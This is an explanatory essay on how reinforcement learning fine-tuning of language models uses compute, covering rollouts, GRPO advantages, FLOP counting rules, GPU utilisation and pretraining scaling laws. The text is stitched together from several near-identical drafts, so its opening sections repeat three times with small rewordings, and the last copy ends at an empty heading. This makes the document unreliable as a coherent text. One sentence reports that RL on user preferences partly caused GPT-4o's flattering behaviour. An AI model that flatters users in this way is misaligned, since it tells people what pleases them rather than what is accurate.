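# Forecasting compute scaling for reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

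## How RL fine-tuning uses compute, and what a forecast of it has to predict

Large language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or software changes, and each attempt receives a score. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Early reasoning models used far less computing power for RL than for pretraining. Some later ones used comparable amounts, and forecasters disagree about how much further RL compute can grow and how much this will improve the models.

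A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. During pretraining, the model processes a very large corpus and assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. The corpus contains the actual next token, so training can correct the model at every position. The training algorithm computes a loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Because the text already exists, the hardware can process thousands of positions at once.

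### One step of RL fine-tuning

RL starts from tasks without example text to imitate, so the system must produce its own training data. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the work among a generator that runs the model, an environment that returns scores, and a trainer that changes the weights.

A step begins when the system draws a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the generator produces a group of rollouts, usually 8 or 16. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, including the reasoning tokens the model writes before its answer. The environment then gives each rollout an outcome reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, by checking the answer against a known one or by running tests on the code. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The trainer then raises the probability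 of the tokens in above-average rollouts, lowers it for those in below-average rollouts, and sends the new weights to the generator.

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group. When 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes these advantages about 1.73 and −0.58. The division gives rare successes more weight, so a lone success among 16 attempts would get 3.87. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, started from this scheme, with 16 rollouts for each of 48 prompts, or 768 per update. They also capped how strongly any one token could move the weights, since the model under training may already differ from the version that generated the rollout.

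When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, though generating the rollouts still uses compute. This can happen often, when tasks are too easy or too hard. In one run by Chen and colleagues, which trained the open model GLM-5 on coding tasks, every rollout succeeded on an average of 55% of the problems.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), scores each attempt against its group's average. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network, which saves memory, but it needs more attempts at each prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point when it compares GRPO with the earlier RL used to make chatbots agreeable. In that earlier RL, people compare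 answers, developers fit a reward model to their preferences, and the reward model scores new answers. Its score estimates what people would like, whereas a test suite checks whether the code ran. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) attributes the flattering behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to RL on user preferences.

The two kinds overlap. For writing or medical advice, where no program can check the answer, developers have a second model grade each rollout against a written rubric. The newer kind rewards success on hard tasks, and models tend to succeed on them by writing long chains of reasoning. Generating many of these long rollouts per prompt, over many steps, produces a lot of tokens, which uses a lot of compute.

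### Counting the operations

The usual unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point addition or multiplication. To process one token, a model uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N active parameters. N counts only active parameters because many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on any given token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, bringing the total to about 6N FLOP per token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to methods behind a widely used database of AI models, gives the rule for pretraining as compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

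In RL, the model first generates each token, which takes 2N FLOPs, and then trains on it, which takes 6N. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore calculates the compute for a whole training run as 6N for every pretraining token plus 8N for every rollout token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses 8N, or 10N when the method runs a frozen reference copy of the model to keep the new one from drifting too far.

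To get a sense of scale, suppose a developer pretrains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. It then runs 1,000 RL steps, each with 512 prompts, 16 rollouts per prompt and 10,000 tokens per rollout.

| Quantity (invented example) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 1,000 × 512 × 16 | 8.2 million |
| Rollout tokens | 8.2 million × 10,000 | 82 billion |
| Generation | 2 × 30 billion × 82 billion | 0.5e22 FLOP |
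| Training on rollouts | 6 × 30 billion × 82 billion | 1.5e22 FLOP |
| RL compute | sum of the two | about 2e22 FLOP |
| Pretraining compute | 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8e24 FLOP |
| RL share of the total | 2e22 ÷ (1.8e24 + 2e22) | about 1% |

(2e22 means 2 followed by 22 zeros.) The eight million attempts at hard problems use about 1% of the total compute. To match pretraining, the developer would have to use about 90 times as much compute for the RL run, for example with rollouts ten times as long and nine times as many steps.

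The factor of 8 applies only if the trainer uses every token the generator produces, and often it doesn't. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model that dropped every group whose responses all received the same reward before training. Generation, including reading the prompts, then took 89% of the FLOP, compared with 25% under the 8N rule. The total was about 2.25N FLOP per token the generator read or produced, so multiplying all those tokens by 8N would overstate the compute by a factor of about 3.5.

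A forecaster who knows only how many tokens the trainer used can make the opposite error and underestimate compute. In one run by Chen and colleagues, the system launched more rollouts than it needed and threw away 60% of them, mostly because they were slow to finish. If every discarded rollout had run to full length, the compute per trained token would have been 11N rather than 8N.

Agents that use tools also need compute to read what the tools return. Reflection AI reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its model processed more fresh input tokens than it generated through much of its RL run, even though the system reused over 94% of earlier context from a cache. The 2N and 6N rules also leave out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of computing infrastructure, adds a term for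 it that grows with the length of the text. Reflection AI put the omission at about 2% in pretraining, but it should be larger with rollouts of a hundred thousand tokens.

The simple count is still useful, but these complications mean that two careful people can estimate the compute for the same run and differ by a factor of two or three. For example, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* uses 6 FLOP per parameter per token in its estimate for one small model, which leaves out generation.

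### Why GPU-hours and FLOP give different shares

Developers more often disclose how many chips they used and for how long than how many operations the chips performed. To estimate the operations from the chip time, an analyst needs the utilisation, which is the FLOP performed for the model's computation divided by the FLOP the chips could have performed at peak speed. Epoch AI's guide gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, though utilisation can be lower with newer hardware or more complicated models. Reflection AI reports 21% for pretraining at a steady pace and 18% when it includes the slow periods after restarts.

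RL does worse, mainly because of generation. A model writes one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip fetches the active weights and the stored record of the text so far (the KV cache) from memory, then does very little arithmetic with them, so its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch this data, as the main limit on generation speed. Generating many rollouts side by side helps because they can all use the same fetch of the weights. But each rollout needs its own cache, and long rollouts fill the memory quickly.

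Rollouts vary widely in how long they take. In Reflection AI's run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, while roughly 2% took more than an hour. In about one in five training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. A system that waits for the slowest rollout leaves most of its chips idle in the meantime. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that in one step of a run on such a system, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. It also found that generation took 91% of RL time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. *TAILROLL* (2026) found that generation took a smaller share of RL time, 50–76%, across its own workloads.

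Most large systems now overlap generation and training. The trainer sends out new weights while rollouts are still in progress, and the generator finishes those rollouts with the new weights, so a single rollout may come from several versions of the model. Khatri and colleagues found that this approach reached a given level of performance with less compute than a scheme with more waiting. Overlap does not remove the imbalance between generation and training. Reflection AI used between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs for generation for each one used for training. In the run that discarded 60% of its rollouts, Chen and colleagues gave 192 GPUs to generation and 64 to training, but the trainer still spent 30% of its time waiting for data and reached only 10.5% utilisation.

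Those figures allow a rough estimate of the generating GPUs' utilization. For each trained token, the trainer performed 6N FLOP and the generator performed between 2N and 5N, depending on how much of each discarded rollout had been generated. With three times as many GPUs on generation, each generating GPU performed between about a ninth and a little over a quarter as many operations as each training GPU, not counting those used to read tool output. That would put generation at perhaps 1–3% of peak.

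A forecaster has to assume a utilisation for RL as a whole. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5–20% in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. I know of no measurement from a frontier run that would settle the figure. Reflection AI used more GPUs for RL than for pretraining, and for longer, but reports utilisation only for pretraining.

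## How RL fine-tuning uses compute, and what a forecast of it has to predict

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. During RL fine-tuning, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or software changes, and receives a score for each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Early reasoning models used far less computing power for RL than for pretraining. Some later ones used comparable amounts for both, and forecasters disagree about how much further RL computing power can grow and how much that growth will improve the models.

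A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. During pretraining, the model processes a very large corpus and assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. The corpus contains the token that actually came next, so the model can learn from every position. The training algorithm computes a loss, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Because the text already exists, the hardware can process thousands of positions at once.

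### One step of RL fine-tuning

RL starts from tasks without worked solutions to imitate, so the system has to produce its own training data. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the work among a generator that runs the model, an environment that returns scores, and a trainer that updates the weights.

A step begins when the system draws a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the generator produces a group of rollouts, usually 8 or 16. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, including the reasoning tokens the model writes before its answer. The environment then gives each rollout an outcome reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, by checking the answer against a known one or by running tests on the code. The trainer raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts that scored above the group's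 average, lowers it for tokens in those that scored below, and sends the new weights to the generator.

A rollout's advantage is A = r − m, where r is its reward and m is the mean reward of its group. When 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. This division gives rare successes more weight, so a lone success among 16 attempts would get 3.87. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) started from this scheme in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts per batch. They also limited how strongly any one token could move the weights, since the model being trained may already differ from the version that wrote the rollout.

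When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though generating the rollouts used compute. This happens when a task is too easy or too hard, and it can happen often. In one of the runs by Chen and colleagues, which trained the open model GLM-5 on coding tasks, all the rollouts in a group succeeded for an average of 55% of the problems.

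*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this way of scoring, which is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves memory by dropping that network, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it needs more attempts at each prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an earlier use of RL on language models, people compare answers, developers fit a reward model to their preferences, and the reward model scores new answers. Its score is an estimate of what people would like, whereas a test suite checks whether the code works. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) attributes the flattering behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to RL on user preferences.

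The two kinds overlap. For writing or medical advice, where no program can check the answer, developers have a second model grade each rollout against a written rubric. The newer kind rewards success on hard tasks, and models tend to succeed on these by writing long chains of reasoning. Training generates many of these long rollouts per prompt, so it uses a lot of tokens and therefore a lot of compute.

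### Counting the operations

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. To process one token, a model uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N active parameters. Only active parameters count because many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on any given token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, bringing the total to about 6N FLOP per token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the research group's database of AI models, gives the resulting rule for pretraining as compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

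In RL, a model with N parameters uses 2N FLOPs to generate each token and then 6N to train on it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore calculates the compute for a whole training run as 6N per pretraining token plus 8N per rollout token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses 8N, or 10N when the method runs a frozen reference copy of the model to keep the new one from drifting too far.

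To get a sense of scale, suppose a developer pretrains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The developer then runs 1,000 RL steps, each with 512 prompts, 16 rollouts per prompt and 10,000 tokens per rollout.

| Quantity (invented example) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 1,000 × 512 × 16 | 8.2 million |
| Rollout tokens | 8.2 million × 10,000 | 82 billion |
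| Generation | 2 × 30 billion × 82 billion | 0.5e22 FLOP |
| Training on rollouts | 6 × 30 billion × 82 billion | 1.5e22 FLOP |
| RL compute | sum of the two | about 2e22 FLOP |
| Pretraining compute | 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8e24 FLOP |
| RL share of the total | 2e22 ÷ (1.8e24 + 2e22) | about 1% |

(2e22 means 2 followed by 22 zeros.) The eight million attempts at hard problems use about 1% of the total compute. To match pretraining, the developer would have to use about 90 times as much compute for the RL run, for example with rollouts ten times as long and nine times as many steps.

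The factor of 8 is correct only if the trainer uses every token the generator produces, and often it doesn't. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model that dropped all groups whose rewards were equal before training. Generation, including reading the prompts, then made up 89% of the FLOP, compared with 25% under the 8N rule. The experiment used about 2.25N FLOP per token the generator processed, so multiplying all those tokens by 8N would overstate the compute by a factor of about 3.5.

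A forecaster who knows only how many tokens the trainer used may instead underestimate compute, because some generated tokens are never trained on. In one run by Chen and colleagues, the system launched more rollouts than it needed and discarded 60% of them because they had failed or had not finished by the time the batch was full. If each discarded rollout had run to full length, the compute per trained token would have been 11N rather than 8N.

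Agents that use tools also need compute to read what the tools return. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on its first open-weight model, notes that new input tokens outnumbered generated ones through much of the RL run, even with a cache that served over 94% of earlier context. The 2N and 6N rules also leave out part of the compute for attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), an infrastructure benchmark, adds a term for this part that grows with text length. Reflection AI put the omission at about 2% in pretraining, but it should be larger with rollouts of a hundred thousand tokens.

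The simple count is still useful despite this, but two careful estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two or three. For instance, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* uses 6 FLOP per parameter per token in its estimate for one small model, which leaves out generation.

### Why GPU-hours and FLOP give different shares

A developer may disclose how many chips it used, and for how long, but not how many operations they performed. To work out the number of operations, an analyst needs the utilisation, which is the FLOP that the model's computation took divided by the FLOP the chips could have performed at peak speed. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, but some runs fall well below that. Reflection AI reports 21% for pretraining at a steady pace and 18% once it includes the slow periods after restarts.

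RL uses chips less efficiently, mainly because of generation. A model writes one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the active weights and a stored record of the text so far (the KV cache) from memory, but it does very little arithmetic with them, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch this data, as the main limit on generation speed. Generating many rollouts side by side helps because one fetch of the weights serves all of them, but each rollout needs its own cache, and long rollouts fill the memory quickly.

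Rollouts vary widely in length, so a system that waits for the slowest one leaves many of its chips idle. In Reflection AI's run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour. In about one training step in five, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. *History Rhymes* (2025) describes a step in which the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. It also reports that generation took 91% of RL time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports a lower share for generation, 50–76%, across a different set of workloads.

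Many systems now overlap generation and training. The trainer sends out new weights while rollouts are still in progress, and the generator continues with those weights, so a single rollout may come from several versions of the model. Khatri and colleagues found that this cut idle time and reached a given level of performance with less compute. But overlap does not remove the imbalance between generation and training. Reflection AI used between 3.9 and 5.4 generation GPUs for each training GPU. In the run that discarded 60% of its rollouts, Chen and colleagues used 192 GPUs for generation and 64 for training, yet the trainer still spent 30% of its time waiting for data, and its utilisation was only 10.5%.

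Those figures allow a rough estimate of how fully the generating GPUs were used. For each trained token, the trainer performed 6N FLOP and the generator performed between 2N and 5N, depending on how much of the discarded rollouts had been generated. Generation had three times as many GPUs as training, so each generating GPU performed between about a ninth and a little over a quarter as many operations as each training GPU, not counting the processing of tool output. That would put generation at perhaps 1–3% of peak throughput.

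It is unclear what utilisation a forecaster should assume for RL as a whole. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pretraining. For RL, it assumes 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Reflection AI used more GPUs for RL than for pretraining, and used them for longer, but it reports utilisation for pretraining and not for RL.

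RL's share of compute can differ considerably depending on whether it is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. Suppose the invented example runs on chips with a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second, the figure Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's H800. Pretraining at 30% utilisation takes about 1.7 million GPU-hours, while the RL run takes about 55,000 at 10% utilisation or 184,000 at 3%. An RL share of 1% in FLOP therefore becomes 3% or 10% in GPU-hours. Utilisation also matters when converting GPU-hours into FLOP. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation when it did this for one developer's RL training, while noting that the figure for RL might differ. If the true figure was 5%, the estimate is six times too high.

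GPU-hours track a developer's spending more closely than FLOP do, while FLOP better measure the computation used to train the model. Neither counts all the resources RL uses. Patel and AJ note that most environments run on CPUs, and Reflection AI spread its environments over more than 20 clusters. Models that grade rollouts also use GPUs, but the 8N rule leaves them out. Developers also spend compute on experiments before a final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, including pretraining, made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. A forecast of RL compute in final runs therefore covers only a small part of spending on research compute.

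### What made pretraining predictable

Researchers have made quantitative forecasts of pretraining for years, and much of the research on RL is an attempt to do the same. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, amount of data and compute. For compute, the law is L = a·C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are fitted constants. Wolfe describes the usual procedure in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*. Researchers measure the loss on text that the model has not seen, count compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, and plot both on logarithmic scales, where a power law is a straight line. If b were, for example, 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%. A developer can fit the line to small runs and extend it to predict the loss of a large one.

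A given compute budget can go to a larger model or to more text, and the trend line for compute alone does not show which split is best. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this in 2022 with equal-compute sweeps, which train models of several sizes on the same budget and give each as many tokens as that budget allows. For example, 1.8e24 FLOP is enough to train a model with 15 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, 30 billion on 10 trillion, or 60 billion on 5 trillion. Loss is higher when the model is too small to make use of all the text or too large for the amount of text it is trained on, so plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve with its minimum at the best size. Repeating the sweep at several budgets shows how the best size grows with compute, and a second power law extends that trend to untried budgets.

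The method gave good guidance, though not at the first attempt. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to increase model size faster than data, while Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that the two should grow at the same pace. Under Hoffmann's rule, a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Shen and colleagues applied the same method to small language models trained on records of chess games, using 11 compute budgets and 10 model sizes. The best model size by loss was close to the best size for solving chess puzzles, which is some evidence that a scaling law for loss can also apply to skill.

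Extrapolation of this kind depends on a smooth measure of performance. Pretraining loss improves by small, regular amounts over many orders of magnitude. RL researchers usually track the pass rate, the share of rollouts that succeed. It cannot exceed 1, so a straight-line trend cannot continue indefinitely, and Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve instead. Average reward can be even harder to extrapolate. Zheng and colleagues trained agents in two game-like environments and found that they could reliably extrapolate a chess-style rating to larger runs, but not average reward. They computed the rating by comparing agents on the same set of levels.

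Forecasting pretraining also depends on a fixed source of data. Two pretraining runs can use the same corpus even if the models differ, but in RL the model generates its own data, which change as it improves. Developers also change the tasks. Reflection AI changed its mixture of tasks five times during the run and added a harder set of software problems 83% of the way through. A curve through the scores of such a run reflects those decisions as well as the added compute.

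The remaining condition is a settled recipe. Khatri and colleagues argue that pretraining has converged on recipes that scale predictably, while RL has no clear standard. A curve fitted to one RL method describes only that method, and another method that looks worse in small runs may overtake it in large ones. These are good reasons to test an RL scaling law before relying on it, but I don't think they prove that no such law exists.

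## How RL fine-tuning uses compute, and what a forecast of it has to predict

Large language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, which comes later, a model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or software changes, and receives a score for each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Early reasoning models used far less computing power for RL than for pretraining. Some later ones used comparable amounts for both, and forecasters disagree about how much further RL compute can grow and how much that growth will improve models.

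A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers; a large model has billions of them. During pretraining, the model processes a very large corpus and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The corpus contains the token that actually came next, so every position provides a correction. The training algorithm computes a loss, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Because the text already exists, the hardware can process thousands of positions at once.

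### One step of RL fine-tuning

RL starts from tasks without worked examples to imitate, so the system has to produce its own training data. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the work among a generator that runs the model, an environment that returns scores, and a trainer that changes the weights.

A step begins when the system draws a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the generator produces a group of rollouts, usually 8 or 16. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, including the reasoning tokens the model writes before its answer. The environment then gives each rollout an outcome reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, by checking the answer against a known one or by running tests on the code. The trainer raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts that scored above their group's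 average, lowers it for tokens in those that scored below, and sends the new weights to the generator.

A rollout's advantage is its reward r minus the mean reward m of its group, or A = r − m. When 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. This division gives rare successes more weight, so a lone success among 16 attempts would get 3.87. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) started from this scheme, with 48 prompts and 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts per batch. It also limited how strongly any one token could move the weights, since the model under training may already differ from the version that generated the rollout.

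When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all their advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from them, even though generating them used compute. This happens when a task is too easy or too hard, and it can happen often. When Chen and colleagues trained the open model GLM-5 on coding tasks, an average of 55% of the problems in one run had only successful rollouts.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this way of scoring, which is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO saves memory by dropping that network but needs more attempts at each prompt, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an earlier use of RL on language models, people compare answers, developers fit a reward model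 to those preferences, and the reward model scores new answers. Its score estimates what people would like, whereas a test suite checks whether code works. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the flattering behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to RL on user preferences.

Some training falls between the two kinds. For writing or medical advice, where no program can check the answer, developers have a second model grade each rollout against a written rubric. The newer kind rewards success on hard tasks, and models tend to succeed on those by writing long chains of reasoning. Training samples many of these long rollouts per prompt, so it uses a lot of compute to generate tokens.

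### Counting the operations

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. To process one token, a model uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N active parameters. Active parameters are the ones used on a given token, which in the many current models that are mixtures of experts are only some of the total. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, bringing the total to about 6N FLOP per token. *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, gives the resulting rule for pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × tokens.

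In RL, the model first generates each token, which takes 2N FLOPs, and then trains on it, which takes another 6N. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore counts the compute for a whole training run as 6N for every pretraining token plus 8N for every rollout token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses 8N, or 10N when the method runs a frozen reference copy of the model to keep the new one from drifting too far.

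To get a sense of scale, suppose a developer pretrains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. It then runs 1,000 RL steps, each with 512 prompts, 16 rollouts per prompt and 10,000 tokens per rollout.

| Quantity (invented example) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 1,000 × 512 × 16 | 8.2 million |
| Rollout tokens | 8.2 million × 10,000 | 82 billion |
| Generation | 2 × 30 billion × 82 billion | 0.5e22 FLOP |
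| Training on rollouts | 6 × 30 billion × 82 billion | 1.5e22 FLOP |
| RL compute | sum of the two | about 2e22 FLOP |
| Pretraining compute | 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8e24 FLOP |
| RL share of the total | 2e22 ÷ (1.8e24 + 2e22) | about 1% |

(2e22 means 2 followed by 22 zeros.) The eight million attempts at hard problems use about 1% of the total compute. To match pretraining, the developer would have to multiply the RL run's compute by about 90, for example by making rollouts ten times as long and running nine times as many steps.

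The factor of 8 holds only if the trainer uses every token the generator writes, and often it doesn't. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model that dropped all groups with equal rewards before training. Generation, including reading the prompts, then made up 89% of the FLOP, compared with 25% under the 8N rule. Total compute was about 2.25N FLOP per token the generator processed, so multiplying all those tokens by 8N would have overstated it by a factor of about 3.5.

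A forecaster who knows only how many tokens the trainer used will instead underestimate compute. In one run by Chen and colleagues, the system launched more rollouts than it needed and discarded 60% of them because they had failed or were unfinished when the batch filled. If every discarded rollout had run to full length, the compute per trained token would have been 11N rather than 8N.

Tool use adds another complication because the model has to read what the tools return. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the company's first open-weight model, notes that fresh input tokens outnumbered generated ones through much of the RL run, despite cache-hit rates above 94%. The 2N and 6N rules also leave out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of computing infrastructure,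 adds a term for it that grows with the length of the text. Reflection AI put the omission at about 2% in pretraining, but it should be larger with rollouts of a hundred thousand tokens.

The simple count is still useful, but these complications mean that two careful estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two or three. For example, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates compute for one small model using 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which leaves out generation.

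### Why GPU-hours and FLOP give different shares

A developer may disclose how many chips it used, and for how long, without saying how many operations they performed. To estimate the operations from the chip time, an analyst needs the utilisation, which is the FLOP that the model's computation took divided by the FLOP the chips could have performed at peak speed. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, but Reflection AI reports 21% for pretraining at a steady pace and 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

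RL uses chips less efficiently, mainly because of generation. A model writes one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the active weights and a stored record of the text so far (the KV cache) from memory. It does very little arithmetic with them, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch this data, as the main limit on generation speed. Generating many rollouts in parallel helps because one fetch of the weights serves all of them, but each rollout needs its own cache, and long rollouts fill the memory quickly.

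Rollouts vary widely in length, and a system that waits for the slowest one leaves many of its chips idle. In Reflection AI's run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour. In about one training step in five, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. *History Rhymes* (2025) describes a step in which the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. It also reports that generation took 91% of RL time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. *TAILROLL* (2026) gives a lower range for generation's share of RL time, 50–76%, across a different set of workloads.

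Many systems now overlap generation and training. The trainer sends out new weights while rollouts are still in progress, and the generator continues those rollouts with the new weights, so a single rollout may come from several versions of the model. Khatri and colleagues found that this cut idle time and reached a given level of performance with less compute. Generation still needs more GPUs than training, however. Reflection AI used between 3.9 and 5.4 generation GPUs for each training GPU. In the run that discarded 60% of its rollouts, Chen and colleagues used 192 GPUs for generation and 64 for training, yet the trainer still spent 30% of its time waiting for data, and its utilisation was only 10.5%.

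Those figures give a rough estimate of how heavily the generating GPUs were used. For each trained token, the trainer performed 6N FLOP and the generator performed between 2N and 5N, depending on how much of the discarded rollouts had been generated. Generation had three times as many GPUs as training, so each generating GPU performed between about a ninth and a little over a quarter as many operations as each training GPU, not counting those used to read tool output. That would put generation at perhaps 1–3% of peak throughput.

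It is unclear what utilisation a forecaster should assume for RL as a whole. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pretraining. For RL, it assumes 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. Reflection AI used more GPUs for RL than for pretraining, and used them for longer, but it reports utilisation only for pretraining.

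RL's share of compute changes a good deal depending on whether it is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. If the invented example runs on chips with a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second, the figure that Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's H800, pretraining at 30% utilisation needs about 1.7 million GPU-hours. The RL run needs about 55,000 at 10% utilisation or 184,000 at 3%. An RL share of 1% in FLOP therefore becomes 3% or 10% in GPU-hours. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation when it converted one developer's RL GPU-hours into FLOP, while noting that RL might differ. If the true figure was 5%, the estimate is six times too high.

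GPU-hours are a better measure of what a developer pays than FLOP, which are closer to the amount of computation used to train the model. Neither includes the CPUs that, as Patel and AJ note, run most environments. Reflection AI spread its environments over more than 20 clusters. Models that grade rollouts also use GPUs, but the 8N rule leaves them out. Developers also use compute for experiments before a final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, including pretraining, made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. A forecast of RL compute in final runs therefore covers only a small part of what developers spend on research and development compute.

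### What made pretraining predictable

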